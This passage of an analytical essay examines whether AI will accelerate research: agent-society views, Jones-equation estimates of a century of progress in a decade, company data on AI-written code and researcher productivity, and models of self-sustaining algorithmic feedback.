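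The three researchers, all on a Google team, see AI as the next step in this sequence. Language models learn from what people have written to one another. In a study that two of the researchers co-wrote, models that reason step by step simulated arguments between different points of view. Encouraging these arguments accounted for the models' better performance on hard problems. AI agents can also make copies of themselves, give each copy part of a task and combine the results.

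They therefore expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city". If they are right, the rules for how agents work together would matter as much as any one model's ability. They propose institutions in which some AI systems check others, much as courts and auditors check people. They also warn that policies designed to guard against a single all-powerful machine may address a technology that never exists.

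The historical part of this argument probably understates the role of individual brains, since larger brains and richer cultures made each other possible in the simulations by Muthukrishna and his co-authors. The internal debates are good evidence that arguing improves reasoning, but weak evidence about who will control AI. One company could own an entire society of agents, and that society could still become far more capable than everyone else. Evans and colleagues describe the form of a takeoff but give no equation or estimate for its speed.

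### The case for a century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse do estimate a speed. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution, and they make three main assumptions:

1. AI systems will together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do, probably within two decades. The fast decade begins soon after that, not in 2025.
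2. AI research effort will then keep growing much faster than human effort. Their conservative case is fivefold growth a year, with no further increase in the size of training runs and no self-sustaining feedback from better software.
3. Large amounts of extra thinking can make up for much of the shortage of experiments and equipment.

In Jones's equation, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, research effort has to rise 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast at once, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so to keep up that pace, effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent. Over ten years that is another 29-fold increase, or about 620-fold in total. If effort instead grows fivefold a year, it rises about ten million-fold over a decade, which in this model produces more than 300 years of progress at the recent rate.

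To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which leaves a wide margin. But the margin depends on λ staying at 0.75 even with ten million times as much effort. In a footnote, they consider the case where researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that can't run at the same time. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They acknowledge that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under that assumption.

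The value of λ might change if, as Evans and colleagues suggest, organisation determines what a group of AI agents can achieve, because it would then also determine how much adding more agents helps. A hundred times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.75, but only ten times as fast if it is 0.5. Better institutions could raise λ, while agents that duplicate one another's work would lower it. MacAskill and Moorhouse take their value of λ from human research, and nobody has measured it for a large society of AI agents.

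The two accounts are compatible, because a century of progress could happen in a decade without a single dominant mind or a singularity. Ord similarly notes that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of AI progress every year without changing the shape of the growth curve. Human decisions would not speed up to match. If the last century's events had happened ten times as fast, only about three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima.

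### How much AI contributes to AI research now

AI companies supply most of the evidence about their own research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff began using chatbots in 2023 to generate short pieces of code, and later used agents that could write and edit whole files. In an August risk report covered by Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production software.

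AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up the work by an equally large amount. In the same report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Individual employees report larger gains. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which the researchers consider very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also found that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In April 2026, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model chose the next step in research better than people did 64 per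 cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

OpenAI's figures show rapidly growing use of AI in research. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures measure inputs to research, so they can't establish how much faster research became.

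### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if that product is above 1.

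The first factor is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate that it rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The third is how much research effort each extra point adds. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, each point has to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

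Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, which would mean that each point added about 9 per cent. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to meet the threshold for self-sustaining feedback. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

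That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If productivity only doubled, each point added about 4 per cent. But if the whole doubling happened over the last five points, each added about 15 per cent, right at the threshold. An average over 16 points can therefore hide a recent change. The return to research is also uncertain. The researchers cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent per point would exceed it.

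Spending offers another way to estimate the last quantity. By the researchers' formula, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI workers to reach 15 per cent, even if the value of better AI workers is at the top of its estimated range. No company has published the share it actually spends on this.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation leaves out the money that more capable AI systems earn, which companies can spend on more chips. Including this income would strengthen the feedback. However, some improvements may work only in larger training runs, so better algorithms would achieve less if the supply of chips stopped growing.

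Even if the feedback passed the threshold, the acceleration might be temporary. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. A necessary step that AI does not improve can also limit the overall gain. If two steps each take half of the computing power and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient.

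Progress could also accelerate in only some abilities. AI systems can practise programming and mathematics with quick, automatic checks, and these skills help improve algorithms. Many other jobs lack such checks or depend on information that isn't in any training data. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in a narrow set of skills than across the whole economy.
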